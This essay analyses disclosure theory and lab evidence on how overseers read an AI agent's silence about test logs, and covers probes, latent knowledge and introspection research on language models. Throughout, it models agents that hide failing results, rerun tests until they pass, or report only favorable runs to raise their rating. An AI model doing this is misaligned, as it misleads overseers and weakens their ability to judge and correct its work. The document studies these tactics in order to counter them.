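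This cannot happen if the probability of holding each piece of evidence is independent of the true value and of the other pieces. Lichtig and Weksler prove that, under that condition, the receiver is never worse off when those probabilities rise. Shin's models meet the condition. In the software example, raising θ from 0.5 to 0.8 halves the overseer's average squared error per test, from 1/6 to 1/12, even though agents hide more failures. But an agent that stops testing after its first pass violates the condition, because the number of results it holds depends on how good the software is.

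### Choosing whether to test, and with what

An agent may also decide not to test at all. If testing is free and the overseer cannot see whether the agent has tested, the agent has no reason to skip it, because it can always keep quiet about a bad result. Every agent then has a log, and the unraveling argument applies again.

When testing has a cost, agents have a reason to stay ignorant. In the single-log example, quality x is uniform between 0 and 1. If no agent tests, a silent agent is rated 1/2. An agent that tests in secret can report x whenever it is above 1/2, which raises its rating by 1/8 on average, so it will test only if the cost is below 1/8. But if every agent tests, a silent agent is rated 0, and testing raises an agent's rating by 1/2 on average. At any cost between 1/8 and 1/2, both patterns are stable. When all agents test, they bear the cost even though their average rating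 would be the same if none did. An agent's claim that it ran no tests is therefore easier to believe when the cost of testing is high.

The sender may also be able to choose what the test reveals. DeMarzo and colleagues studied a sender that chooses its test in private and cares only about its average rating. Such a sender chooses a test that makes the silence value as low as possible. Lichtig and Weksler conclude that if the available tests can be ranked by accuracy, the sender picks the most accurate one, which is also best for the receiver.

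That conclusion depends on how the sender breaks ties. Suppose a quarter of agents have no log, so the others withhold logs that prove their quality is below 1/3. A test that reveals only whether quality is above 1/3 gives the same silence value as a complete log. The agent would have hidden any result below 1/3 anyway, and the overseer's average rating of agents above 1/3 does not change. The agent is therefore indifferent between the two tests, although the overseer learns much less from the coarse one.

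In Shishkin's *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure* (2022), the sender has a reason to prefer a coarse test. An entrepreneur designs a test of her project to persuade an investor to fund it. The test produces evidence with a fixed probability, which Shishkin calls its reliability. If she gets evidence, she decides whether to disclose it, as in Dye's model. The investor funds the project if its expected quality exceeds the value of an alternative that only he knows, and middling-to-good alternatives are the most likely.

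Detail about bad projects does not help the entrepreneur, because she would conceal it. Detail about very good projects can hurt her. An investor who is already convinced that a project is good will usually accept it, and further good news makes acceptance only slightly more likely. She does better if all good projects get the same favorable rating. For these two reasons, she chooses a pass/fail test when reliability is low. When reliability is high, she chooses a test that gives the worst projects one rating and the best projects another, but reveals the exact quality of those in between.

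Shishkin finds that a more reliable test comes with a higher pass mark if the investor can see which test the entrepreneur chose, but a lower one if he sees the test only when she discloses a result. In the second case, greater reliability makes silence more suspicious, and the entrepreneur responds by making the test easier to pass. An overseer who makes an agent's tests more reliable, but lets the agent write them in private, could therefore end up with easier tests. How far this carries over depends on what the overseer does with the ratings, because the argument relies on very high ratings being worth little more to the agent than high ones.

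### Extra experiments in private

A sender may also keep experimenting until it gets a result it likes. Drug companies must register some clinical trials before a regulator approves the drug, but they can run others afterwards without registering them. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) notes that companies sometimes conceal the results of these later trials, even though the law requires companies to report them. Of 4,209 trials that were due to report in 2018 and 2019, only about 41 percent did so within the required year.

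In Dai and colleagues' model, the sender publicly chooses a first experiment, and the receiver sees its result. The sender can then run up to t more experiments in private and disclose whichever results it likes. Only the sender knows t. They compare the sender's payoff with what it could earn if it could promise not to run any more experiments, which they call the commitment payoff.

Their main example has a good state and a bad state, and three actions that are worth 0, 2 and 3 to the sender. The sender could be an agent whose overseer rejects a piece of software, uses it for small jobs or uses it everywhere. She rejects it if the probability that it is sound is below 1/3 and uses it everywhere if the probability is above 2/3. Suppose the probability starts at 1/6. The agent's best first test passes all sound software and 40 percent of unsound software. Out of 60 programs, 10 are sound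 and 50 are not, so the test passes 10 sound programs and 20 unsound ones. A passing program is therefore sound with probability 1/3, just enough for the overseer to use it for small jobs. Half of all programs pass, so the agent gets 2 half the time, or 1 on average.

Now suppose that half of the agents can secretly run a second test that settles the matter, but the overseer doesn't know which ones. Those who can run it and have sound software will do so and prove that it is sound. The group with nothing further to show then contains only 5 of the 10 sound programs, along with 20 unsound ones. The overseer gives each program in this group a 1/5 chance of being sound, so she rejects them all. The agents' average payoff falls from 1 to 1/4. They would do better to begin with a test that reveals everything, which earns them 1/2 on average. Dai and colleagues prove that no equilibrium of this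 example gives the sender its full commitment payoff.

This happens because the overseer doesn't know how many tests an agent can run. If she knew that every agent could run exactly one more, an agent could run an uninformative test and show her the result, which would prove that it was hiding nothing. In general, a sender that can run a known number of experiments can run them all and disclose every result. Dai and colleagues also show that when the receiver is almost certain of the number, some equilibrium gives the sender nearly its commitment payoff. The loss is unavoidable when the receiver considers many numbers plausible and the sender could still gain by revealing more after its preferred first experiment. If the number has no upper limit, there is always an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything at the outset, because nothing it showed later could remove the suspicion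 that it was hiding a result.

Dai and colleagues write about prosecutors and drug companies, but their argument extends to an AI agent that runs an unreliable test many times and reports a single run. Suppose sound software passes a run 90 percent of the time, faulty software passes 30 percent of the time, and the two are equally common. If the agent ran the test once, a pass raises the probability that the software is sound to 75 percent. If it ran the test up to ten times and reported the first pass, the probability is only 51 percent, because faulty software also passes at least once in 97 percent of cases. An overseer who considers these two testing procedures equally likely should put the probability at 60 percent, so an honest agent that ran the test once loses most of the credit for its pass. The overseer can prevent this by having the system that executes the tests count the runs.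 She can then infer that any unreported result was a failure, so the agent gains nothing by leaving it out.

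## How people and language models interpret silence in experiments

In most of the models so far, the receiver draws the right conclusion from silence. A real receiver may be too trusting and infer too little from silence when the sender almost certainly has evidence (p near 0), or be too harsh when p is high and most silent senders have nothing to show. Researchers who study real markets find it hard to tell either mistake from sound judgment because they rarely know what evidence a silent company had. Researchers in a laboratory do know, because they hand out the evidence themselves.

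### A number from 1 to 5

In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) tested premise 3 on 324 people, most of them undergraduates. In each of 45 rounds, a computer paired them anonymously and showed the sender a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender could report the number or stay silent, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number, in steps of one half. The receiver earned more for a more accurate guess, and the sender earned more when the guess was higher. Everyone knew that the sender always had a number, so p was 0. Under the unraveling argument, senders should report every number above 1, and receivers should guess 1 after silence.

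Some groups learned the true number after every round and others got no feedback. The table compares groups whose members switched at random between the two roles.

| | No feedback | Feedback after each round |
|---|---|---|
| Senders with a 1 who reported it | 11% | 11% |
| Senders with a 2 who reported it | 43% | 50% |
| Senders with a 3 who reported it | 78% | 85% |
| Senders with a 4 who reported it | 93% | 96% |
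| Senders with a 5 who reported it | 93% | 95% |
| Average number when the sender was silent | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.28 | 1.90 |

Without feedback, receivers guessed about half a point too high when senders stayed silent. Their guesses were below 3, the average of all five numbers, so they were somewhat skeptical, but not skeptical enough. This made it profitable to hide a 2, and more than half of the senders who had one did so. When Jin and colleagues later asked senders what receivers had guessed after silence, their average answer was 2.14, which was quite accurate. Receivers were less accurate about senders, and thought they had reported only 28 percent of twos when the true figure was 43 percent.

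The most profitable guess after silence was 1.5, because senders hid many twos and some threes. Even a guess of 2 would have earned more than a guess of 1, which is what the theory predicts. How skeptical a receiver should be depends on what senders actually do, and senders withhold more when they expect receivers to be trusting.

Some of the error was unrelated to silence. Receivers guessed 1.53 on average when the sender had reported a 1, so some were confused or being generous. Jin and colleagues estimated both effects from the guesses about reported numbers and found that these effects could not account for the guesses after silence. Their model fitted much better once it allowed receivers to give some weight to the naive belief that silence carries no information. But they could not estimate that weight precisely. For the groups without feedback in the table, it could be anywhere from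 3 to 56 percent.

Receivers lost about the same share of their possible earnings when the payoffs were ten times as large. They also made a similar error, relative to the length of the scale, when there were ten numbers instead of five. With numbers from 1 to 10, they guessed 3.42 after silence when the true average was 2.62. The number of possible values also made little difference in the sixteen laboratory markets in Ueeda (2001), *Does manager voluntarily disclose private information?*, where sellers usually disclosed even the worst values. Ueeda had suspected that it mattered because earlier experiments came closest to full disclosure when there were only three possible values.

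Receivers guessed more accurately after silence when they learned the true number each round. Over the last 15 rounds, they guessed 1.50 on average when the true average was 1.46, while receivers without feedback guessed 2.09 against a true average of 1.67. General information about senders' behavior did not help in the same way. At the end, Jin and colleagues showed participants how often senders in their session had reported and withheld each number, which was enough to work out the correct guess, but guesses after silence did not fall significantly over the next five rounds. The overseer of an AI agent will seldom get feedback on her own guesses, because she would need to see the logs that the agent left out.

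### Senders who may have nothing to report

A guess of 2.28 was too high because every sender had a number. Suppose that one sender in five had none, and that the rest behaved as they did in the groups without feedback. The average number when senders stayed silent would then have been about 2.28, and the receivers would have been right. If half of the senders had no number, the average would have been 2.67, and the same guess would have been too low by nearly as much as it was too high in the experiment. The experiment can't show whether people adjust their skepticism to p, because it didn't vary p.

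King and Wallin (1991), in *Voluntary Disclosures When Seller Level of Information Is Unknown*, studied voluntary disclosure in a laboratory market. The details here come from a later summary by Ueeda. A seller offered an asset whose possible values ran from 15 to 85 in steps of 10, all equally likely. The probability that the seller did not know the value was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, and buyers knew which probability applied.

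With these numbers, Dye's model predicts that at p = 0.1, informed sellers will withhold values of 15 and 25, and buyers will value a silent seller's asset at about 29. At p = 0.3, it predicts that informed sellers will also withhold 35, and that buyers' valuation will rise to about 38.

According to Ueeda, sellers withheld a wider range of values as p rose. Disclosure therefore fell as sellers became less likely to be informed, as Dye's model predicts, but the model's exact predictions failed. At p = 0, sellers were silent in 8 of 34 cases where the theory predicted full disclosure. In *Hiding a Flaw?*, Farina and Leccese (2025) consider these results, and those of a similar 2003 experiment, broadly consistent with the theory.

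This is modest support. With only eight possible values, the model's predictions for p = 0.1 and p = 0.3 differ by a single step. The result also concerns sellers' behavior, which suggests that they expected buyers to be more lenient when p was higher but doesn't show that buyers were lenient enough. Jin and colleagues point out that auctions of this kind introduce their own biases. The highest bidder sets the price, so a single trusting buyer can make silence profitable even if the others are suspicious. Since p never went above 0.3, the experiment also provides little evidence about whether people are too harsh when most senders have nothing to show.

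### Partial disclosure

Farina and Leccese give a reason not to infer what receivers think from what senders do. They repeated the number game with 120 students, without feedback. Half of the students played a version in which the sender had two numbers and could report both, one or neither. Farina and Leccese expected a receiver to find a blank more suspicious when it appeared beside a reported number than when the sender reported nothing.

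The senders expected this too. In the two-number version, they reported 51 percent of twos and 16 percent of ones, compared with 29 percent and 6 percent in the one-number version. When they reported only one number, the number they hid was lower than or equal to the one they reported 87 percent of the time. But the receivers did not become more suspicious.

| | One number, hidden | Two numbers, both hidden | Two numbers, one hidden |
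|---|---|---|---|
| What senders expected receivers to guess | 1.98 | 1.97 | 1.75 |
| What receivers guessed | 2.25 | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| True average of the hidden numbers | 1.79 | 1.91 | 1.83 |

Receivers were less skeptical with two numbers than with one. They treated the two decisions as unrelated and thought it quite possible that the hidden number was higher than the one they could see. Senders who reported a 2 therefore earned less than they could have by hiding it. Anyone who saw only the disclosure rates would have wrongly concluded that receivers had become more skeptical. Senders got no feedback, so they couldn't discover their mistake. They might have hidden more twos if they had known.

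A sender with more evidence can show good results in place of a bad one without leaving a visible gap. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) gave the sender N noisy signals about the true state and let him show at most K of them. K was 1 or 3, and N was 10, 50 or equal to K.

The earlier unreliable test illustrates why N matters. Sound software passes it 90 percent of the time and faulty software 30 percent, and the two are equally common. Suppose the agent may attach three results and shows three passes whenever it can.

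| Runs available to the agent | Faulty software that can show three passes | Chance that software with three passes is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 96% |
| 10 | 62% | 62% |
| 50 | nearly all | 50% |

The same three passes are strong evidence in the first row and worthless in the last.

Most senders in the experiment behaved roughly as the theory predicts. When N was equal to K, they often concealed bad signals, and when N was larger, they filled the available space with good ones. Receivers became more skeptical of the same message as N rose, so they understood the general idea, but their guesses were still too high in every version of the game. Their errors were of similar size whether the sender had left a gap or picked out his best signals. Selection caused more error overall because it was much more common.

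A minority of senders refused to show good signals when the true state was bad, apparently because they did not want to deceive anyone. Messages were therefore more informative than the theory predicts, especially when N was 50. The obvious remedy of requiring senders to show exactly K signals does little when N is large, because senders already show K. When N equals K, the effect of this rule is unclear, because it would remove the informative silences of the senders who refused to deceive.

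Farina and colleagues told everyone the values of N and K, so the excessive trust they found could not come from a wrong belief about how much evidence the sender had. But their receivers, like those in the number games, knew how much evidence the sender had, and Dye's receiver does not.

### Language models as receivers

Language models learn from human writing and might share the human tendency to be too trusting. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) provides some evidence from a game called MIXTALK, in which one model tries to persuade another. The sender might be a job applicant, a patient making an insurance claim or the seller of a used car. It knows 12 or 24 attributes of the case and writes a message about them. The receiver has tools that can check half of the attributes, but it is penalized for each check and can make only a few. It then estimates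 every attribute, including those the sender left out.

Five models played both roles: GPT-5-mini, Grok 4.1 Fast, Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini. For each receiver, Mahmud and colleagues calculated a "pessimism" score, which measures how far the model's estimates of omitted attributes fall below the average it should have expected before reading the message. The score is the sum of these differences, weighted by each attribute's importance to the receiver. A score of zero means that, on balance, the model treated omissions as uninformative.

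With 12 attributes, all five models marked omitted attributes down a little, with scores ranging from 0.03 for GPT-4.1-mini to 0.10 for Grok. With 24 attributes, Kimi scored −0.01, Gemini 0.00 and GPT-4.1-mini −0.02. Senders omitted about 59 percent of what mattered to them in the larger game, compared with 28 percent in the smaller one, so the scores should have risen if the models had marked each omission down as before. These three models seem to have largely stopped treating omission as bad news when there was more of it.

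Mahmud and colleagues also varied how far the receiver could trust the sender's claims, using Grok as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver. In one version, the receiver automatically learned the true value of any attribute the sender mentioned. The sender then had little reason to lie and instead mentioned mainly the favorable attributes. The receiver was more pessimistic about omissions when the sender's claims were less reliable, even though the version with verified claims is closest to the unraveling argument and should have made it very suspicious of omissions. This difference may be partly justified, because claims were also free in the version where the receiver could check nothing, so the sender could not have left something out to save money.

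The models were not necessarily too trusting. In the standard game the sender pays for each claim, so, as in the known-cost model, a receiver should not assume the worst about an omitted attribute when the sender may simply be saving money. The sender also gains from accurate estimates of some attributes, so it has no motive to hide bad news about them. Attributes can also be correlated, so a good one that the sender mentions may justify a higher estimate of one that it omits. Most importantly, the pessimism score compares the receiver's estimates with the prior average, not with the true values of the omitted attributes. Jin and colleagues knew the hidden numbers, so they could tell that people guessed half a point too high. A similar comparison for MIXTALK would show whether the models' small markdowns were too small.

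The game cannot show whether models are too harsh when the sender has no evidence, because the sender always knows every attribute. An overseer model that reads a report without a test log faces a different problem, because the tests may never have been run. Testing how models handle this would require a version of King and Wallin's experiment with models as buyers and values of p well above 0.3.

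## What it means for a language model to have evidence

In the laboratory games, a sender who has seen a 3 has that evidence and can report it, so premise 4 clearly holds. But for a language model, "having" evidence can mean several things, and the right value of p depends on which meaning the overseer has in mind.

Suppose an agent ran its tests at step 50 of a long job and read a log showing that the login test failed. It is now at step 250, writing its report to the overseer. At every step, the language model receives a text that contains its instructions and a record of earlier steps, and it produces the next action from this text. While processing the text, the network computes large sets of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a particular piece of information from them. Whether the agent still has the evidence it read 200 steps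 earlier could mean any of the following:

| Sense | What it requires | The login test at step 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The evidence is in the text that the model receives | The record still contains the log |
| Decodability | A probe can read the evidence from the activations | A probe can tell that the login test failed |
| Use | The evidence changes what the model does | The agent leaves the login page out of its demonstration, and would have included it if the test had passed |
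| Report | The model can state the evidence when asked | Asked whether any test failed, the agent names the login test |

The first sense is the easiest to check. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the software that runs an agent often deletes old entries or replaces them with a summary. If the summary reads "ran the tests", the result is no longer in the input. The log may still be on disk, where the agent could reopen it, and the failure may have left traces, such as a workaround the agent wrote at step 60. But an overseer who knows only that the agent once read the log can't conclude that the agent still has the result.

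Decodability matters only if a probe succeeds at the end of the text, where the model is about to write its report. A probe applied where the log appears can succeed by doing little more than reading the log.

These senses cannot be ranked so that having evidence in one guarantees having it in those below. Evidence can affect what a model does even when the model cannot state it, and a probe can find evidence that has no effect on what the model does. A model can also state facts that appear nowhere in its input, because training has stored them in its parameters, the numbers that make up the network.

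Disclosure in Dye's model requires the last sense, or at least that the agent can find the log and attach it. Strategic withholding requires the third, because an agent cannot omit the login failure to protect its rating if the failure does not influence what it writes. The choice of sense can greatly affect how accurately the overseer rates silent agents. Suppose 90 percent of agents have a log in their input, but only half of all agents can retrieve what it shows, and whether they can is unrelated to the quality of the software. Then p is 0.5. An overseer who checks only whether the log is in the input will set p at 0.1 and rate silent agents at 0.24, when their true average is 0.43.

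### Latent knowledge

The overseer could rerun the login test, but she is worse off if the agent picked up signs of a fault that no test covers. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named the general problem "eliciting latent knowledge". They wanted a training strategy that gets an AI "to report what it knows no matter how [learning] shapes its mind internally" (quoted in Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*).

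In the formal version by Friedl and colleagues, a solution must produce an agent that answers questions about its environment, remains good at its original task, and reports what it believes even when nobody can check the answer. They prove that training based only on feedback about behavior cannot guarantee this.

What counts as latent depends on who is asking. In one of their examples, a drone and its operator receive the same laser measurements, but only the drone's AI can infer the shapes of nearby objects from them. The shapes are latent for the operator even though she has all the data. An overseer with the log open can be in the same position if she does not understand what its error messages imply.

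Christiano had earlier written about "inaccessible" information. A model that predicts what Alice will say next may form a detailed representation of her thoughts, because that helps it predict her words. Developers can check the predicted words against what she says, but they can't check the representation against what she thinks. He calls information accessible if people can check it themselves, or if the simplest model that provides checkable information happens to provide it too. The login result is accessible, but how hard the code will be to maintain in two years may not be, even if the model's representation of the code contains a good estimate.

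Researchers can measure a gap between what a model encodes and what it reports only for questions whose answers they already know. Most evidence on latent knowledge therefore comes from questions that people could answer without the model.

### Answers that the model ranks first and never gives

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to measure hidden knowledge in a language model. A function scores each candidate answer to a question. The model's knowledge of the answer, K, is the proportion of pairs of one correct and one incorrect candidate in which the correct one scores higher. An external function may use only the probabilities the model assigns to output text, while an internal function may also use the model's activations. The model has hidden knowledge if some internal function gives a clearly higher average K than every external function.

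One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. It is easy to get wrong because B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Two of the six candidate answers were correct ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses"), which gives eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Ranking the answers by the probability that the model would write them put the correct answer higher in three of the eight pairs. Ranking them by the probability that the model would call each one true when asked did so in five pairs, and ranking them with a probe on the model's activations did so in all eight.

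The full study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers, added the correct one if it was missing, and had another language model grade them. They trained the probe on separate questions, mostly ones the model could answer. The probe had a higher average K than the best external function in all twelve combinations of model and topic. The average relative gap was 40 percent (for example, 0.7 compared with 0.5). It was 57 percent for Gemma but only 14 percent for Llama.

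In 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. This limits what an overseer gains by asking repeatedly. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the sampled answers, accuracy rose from 21.2 percent to only 23.7 percent. Accuracy would have been 32.0 percent if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

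"Knowledge" here means only ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. In the Volvo example, K was a perfect 1, but the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of 47 percent and "Volvo" 8 percent. If the probe had judged each answer separately with a 50 percent cut-off, it would have rejected all six. The result also depends on how the question is asked. Llama's gap was small because it was much better at confirming a correct answer than at producing it. An overseer who asks whether the login test failed may therefore learn more than one who asks whether there is anything to report.

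### How much of it is hidden

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already visible in the output probabilities. They gave a very small model (0.6 billion parameters) 1,200 logic problems and asked whether each conclusion followed from the premises. Half of the conclusions were valid, but the model answered yes every time. A probe on its activations still scored valid conclusions above invalid ones in 96 percent of comparisons.

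The model's own output scores did nearly as well as the probe. The model always scored "yes" above "no", but the gap was larger for a valid conclusion than for an invalid one in 89 percent of comparisons. Requiring a larger gap before counting an answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent without access to the activations, and putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe outperformed the output scores by less than one percentage point.

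But a misplaced cut-off can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*. K compares answers to the same question, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change K, and one of the external functions already used the model's judgment of whether an answer was true. Villuri and colleagues also report a more damaging finding, that a classifier given only ten surface features of the answer's text matched or beat the probes when models wrote answers freely. Gekhman and colleagues compared their probe mainly with output probabilities, so part of its advantage may come from cues in the wording. They ranked answers of the same type against each other, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

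A probe may also succeed because almost any capable network would encode the answer after reading the same text. Villuri and colleagues trained a probe on a different model, Phi-3.5, which had read the same logic problems. That probe scored 99 percent, better than the probe on the small model. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for factual questions and mathematics. It cites earlier work in which predictors trained on records of a model's past answers did about as well as probes on the model. If the same is true of test logs, the overseer may not need the agent to disclose anything, since she could give its input to another model and ask that model instead.

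*Inside-Out* and the study by Villuri and colleagues both used small models. Calderon and colleagues found in 2026 that the largest models are limited by recall, not by what they encode. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), which cites this finding, tests recall without a probe. It supplies the first token (a word or part of a word) of the correct answer and lets the model complete the rest. For comparison, it supplies incorrect first tokens that begin answers of the same type and were equally probable beforehand. A model that completes the answer only after the correct cue presumably had the information but could not recall it without help.

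### Information that the model does not use

The main objection to probes is that they may find information that the model never uses. Yonatan Belinkov, a co-author of *Inside-Out*, warned of this in 2022. Training a probe to find information in a network's activations does not show that the rest of the network uses it. If a probe can decode the login failure at step 250 but that information has no effect on the report, the agent has omitted the failure without hiding it.

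Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found something close to this. They had three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, play games with hidden information: simple two-player games repeated against an opponent with a fixed strategy, a form of poker, and a word game in which one player has a secret identity. They trained probes to read the hidden facts from the activations just before the model chose its action, and separately asked the model to state those facts. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word, for which they had to use a cruder method.

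They also checked whether the probes were only picking up information already in the prompt. A classifier of the same kind, trained directly on that information, estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did, but this estimate is little more than a count of past moves. Where the answer required a more complicated calculation, the classifier did hardly better than chance, so the models must have done some of that calculation.

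The models made poor use of the result. In the repeated games, choosing the best action given the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95 percent of cases. For Llama 3.1 70B, acting on the estimate would have captured 96 percent of the possible improvement. The age of the evidence may make matters worse. After 15 rounds, the opponent's first and latest moves were the easiest to decode from Llama's activations, and those in the middle were the hardest. A log from step 50 of a 250-step job also falls in between, although a 15-round game is weak evidence about a job of that length.

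To answer Belinkov's objection, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's behavior changes too. Sobotka and colleagues pushed the activations in the direction that their probes associated with a different opponent. In the repeated games, this moved the model's play in the expected direction in around 70 percent of trials, against 50 percent by chance. For one model in the poker game, it did no better than chance. The information has some influence, but such a weak result is hard to interpret. The models may hardly use the information, or they may use it in a form that the probe didn't find.

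Some evidence supports the second possibility. When Sobotka and colleagues varied how many steps of reasoning it took to identify the opponent, the larger models chose the best action most often in the version where a probe had the most trouble identifying him. They suggest that the models may have acted directly on the history of moves, without first working out who the opponent was. So even if an overseer's probe finds no sign of the login failure, the failure may still be affecting the report.

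### Information that the model uses but is not ready to state

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, more directly compares what a model uses with what it can state. The researchers developed a method called the Jacobian lens and applied it mainly to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each token in the model's vocabulary, the method finds the activation pattern that, averaged over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to write that token now or later. Researchers can use these patterns to list the words the model is disposed to say, and can replace one pattern with another.

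The model completed the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the text nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 such problems, such replacements produced the intended answer in 70 percent of cases. This result answers Belinkov's objection much better than a probe's accuracy does, because it shows that the model used the pattern the lens had found.

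Another experiment distinguishes using information from reporting it. A model that continues a text with lines of fixed width has to track how many characters each line contains. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model such a text with different instructions, then repeated each task after replacing every pattern for a number in the forties with the pattern for the corresponding number in the sixties.

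| Task | Numbers that the lens shows | Result | Result after the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | none | Breaks the line at about the right place | No change |
| State the length of the line | at 20 places in the text | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the length | at more places | F | S |

The model used the line length in all three tasks, but the length was in a form the model could state only when the task called for that. The results were similar across eleven passages. The login failure could shape an agent's report in the same way. The agent might praise every feature except the login page, without the failure ever taking a form it could readily state. If the overseer then asked, the agent might name the failure correctly at once, but its earlier silence would be poor evidence that it had been withholding it.

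If having evidence means being able to report it, the overseer's question can change whether the agent has it. This complicates Dye's model, which fixes p before the receiver acts.

The objection to probes also partly applies to the lens. When the model read a passage in Spanish, the lens showed the word "Spanish" whatever the task was. Replacing the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" made the model say that the passage was in French and name Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote in Spanish. The pattern affected only some tasks, so researchers have to test its effect on the behavior they care about.

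Gurnee and colleagues also split the model's representation of a concept into the part the lens covers and the rest. The lens covered only 6 to 7 percent of the variation, yet replacing that part with its counterpart for another concept put the other concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials. Replacing the rest did so in only 5 percent. An ordinary probe could easily rely on the larger part, and would then show little about what the model can state.

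The lens in its basic form finds only concepts that a single token can express. It may find "login", but not "the login test failed because of the change at step 30". In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model. In the same document, Dehaene and Naccache recall earlier work in which a model's account of how it had added two numbers bore little relation to how it had done so. A model may therefore be able to report a result but not where it came from.

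### Asking a model about its own activations

If the log is still in the input, the agent can answer a question about it by consulting the text. To report a sign of a fault that exists only in its activations, the agent would need some access to its own internal state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of such access that Jack Lindsey introduced in 2025. Researchers add the pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices an injected thought. The text the model reads contains no clue to the answer.

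According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials, and almost never claimed to notice an injection when there was none. A "yes" is therefore strong evidence of an injection, but a "no" is only weak evidence against one. If half of the trials contain an injection, a "no" lowers the probability of one only from 50 to 44 percent.

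*Latent Introspection* (2026) found that open-weight models usually deny an injection in their answers, even though their output probabilities show that they detected it. This resembles the small model that answered yes to every logic problem, and suggests that part of the failure lies in the last step from internal state to answer. Training can apparently correct much of this failure. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites work by Rivera and Africa in which light additional training raised detection to up to 95.5 percent, without false alarms.

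It is less clear what the models detect. An injection also makes the text look unusual given the altered activations, so a model might detect only that something is odd. *Latent Introspection* cites experiments in which models couldn't reliably tell a change to their activations from a matched change to their input. Rivera and Africa's models named the right concept in 71 percent of cases, so after training, at least, they detected more than an oddity. But other details in such reports may be made up. Lindsey warns of this when a model describes the injected thought as "overly intense". Similarly, an agent that reports a vague sense of a fault in the login code may be right that there is a fault but wrong about every detail it adds.

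### Unawareness

Economists have studied a different failure of knowledge, in which one party lacks a concept altogether. *Disclosure under Unawareness* (Li and Schipper, 2017) describes a seller whose good has quality 2 or 3 and may also have an extra feature. The feature makes the better version more useful and the worse version less useful. If the seller discloses only that the quality is 2, a buyer who knows the feature is possible should suspect that the good has it and buy one unit, while a buyer who has never thought of the feature buys two. The buyer's unawareness raises the seller's earnings from $4 to $8 and lowers the buyer's payoff from 14 to 8.

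Unlike Dye's receiver, who doubts whether evidence exists and assigns that doubt a probability p, the unaware buyer has no p. She infers nothing from the seller's silence about the feature because she doesn't notice the silence. Li and Schipper tested this by having pairs of students play fifteen rounds with quality alone, then introducing the feature in the sixteenth, either to both players or only to the seller. As they had predicted, full disclosure was less common when the buyer was unaware, but their preliminary results rest on that single round, and the difference was only marginally significant.

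A language model may be the sender and still fail to recognize what matters. An agent's activations might encode that memory use rises with every test, without the agent ever treating this as a fault to report. In Li and Schipper's game, the seller can make the buyer aware of the feature by mentioning it, but loses money if the news is bad. The overseer can similarly draw the agent's attention to a memory leak by asking whether the software has one, and an agent with no motive to hide the leak may answer. But she has to think of memory leaks first. If she doesn't, she is as unaware as Li and Schipper's buyer and can't infer anything about leaks from the agent's silence.

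## Silence that is not strategic

An agent that never treats a memory leak as a fault will leave it out of its report, no matter how the overseer rates the omission. Dye's model rules out such cases because it keeps premise 5, that senders withhold evidence only to raise the receiver's estimate. Without that premise, a sender may be silent because it has no evidence, because it is hiding evidence, or because it left evidence out for non-strategic reasons.

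The following extension of Dye's model and the calculations based on it are the author's own, though parts of the extension have precedents in economics.

### Three reasons for a missing log

Let q = 1 − p be the probability that the agent has a test log. Let λ be the probability that the agent is strategic, meaning that it attaches its log only if that gives it a higher rating than silence would. A non-strategic agent ignores the rating and attaches its log with probability r, the reporting rate. For now, r is the same whatever the log shows.

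The silent agents then fall into three groups:

- agents that have no log, which are a share 1 − q of all agents
- non-strategic agents that have a log and omit it, which are a share q(1 − λ)(1 − r)
- strategic agents that withhold a log below the threshold T, which are a share qλF(T)

The first two groups both have average quality μ, so the overseer can treat them as one. Write A = 1 − q + q(1 − λ)(1 − r) for their combined share and B = qλ for the share of agents that have a log and are strategic. The silence value is

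[Aμ + BF(T)E[x | x < T]] / [A + BF(T)].

Dividing the top and bottom by A + B gives Dye's formula with p replaced by

k = A / (A + B).

In the test-log example, the threshold is therefore T = √k / (1 + √k).

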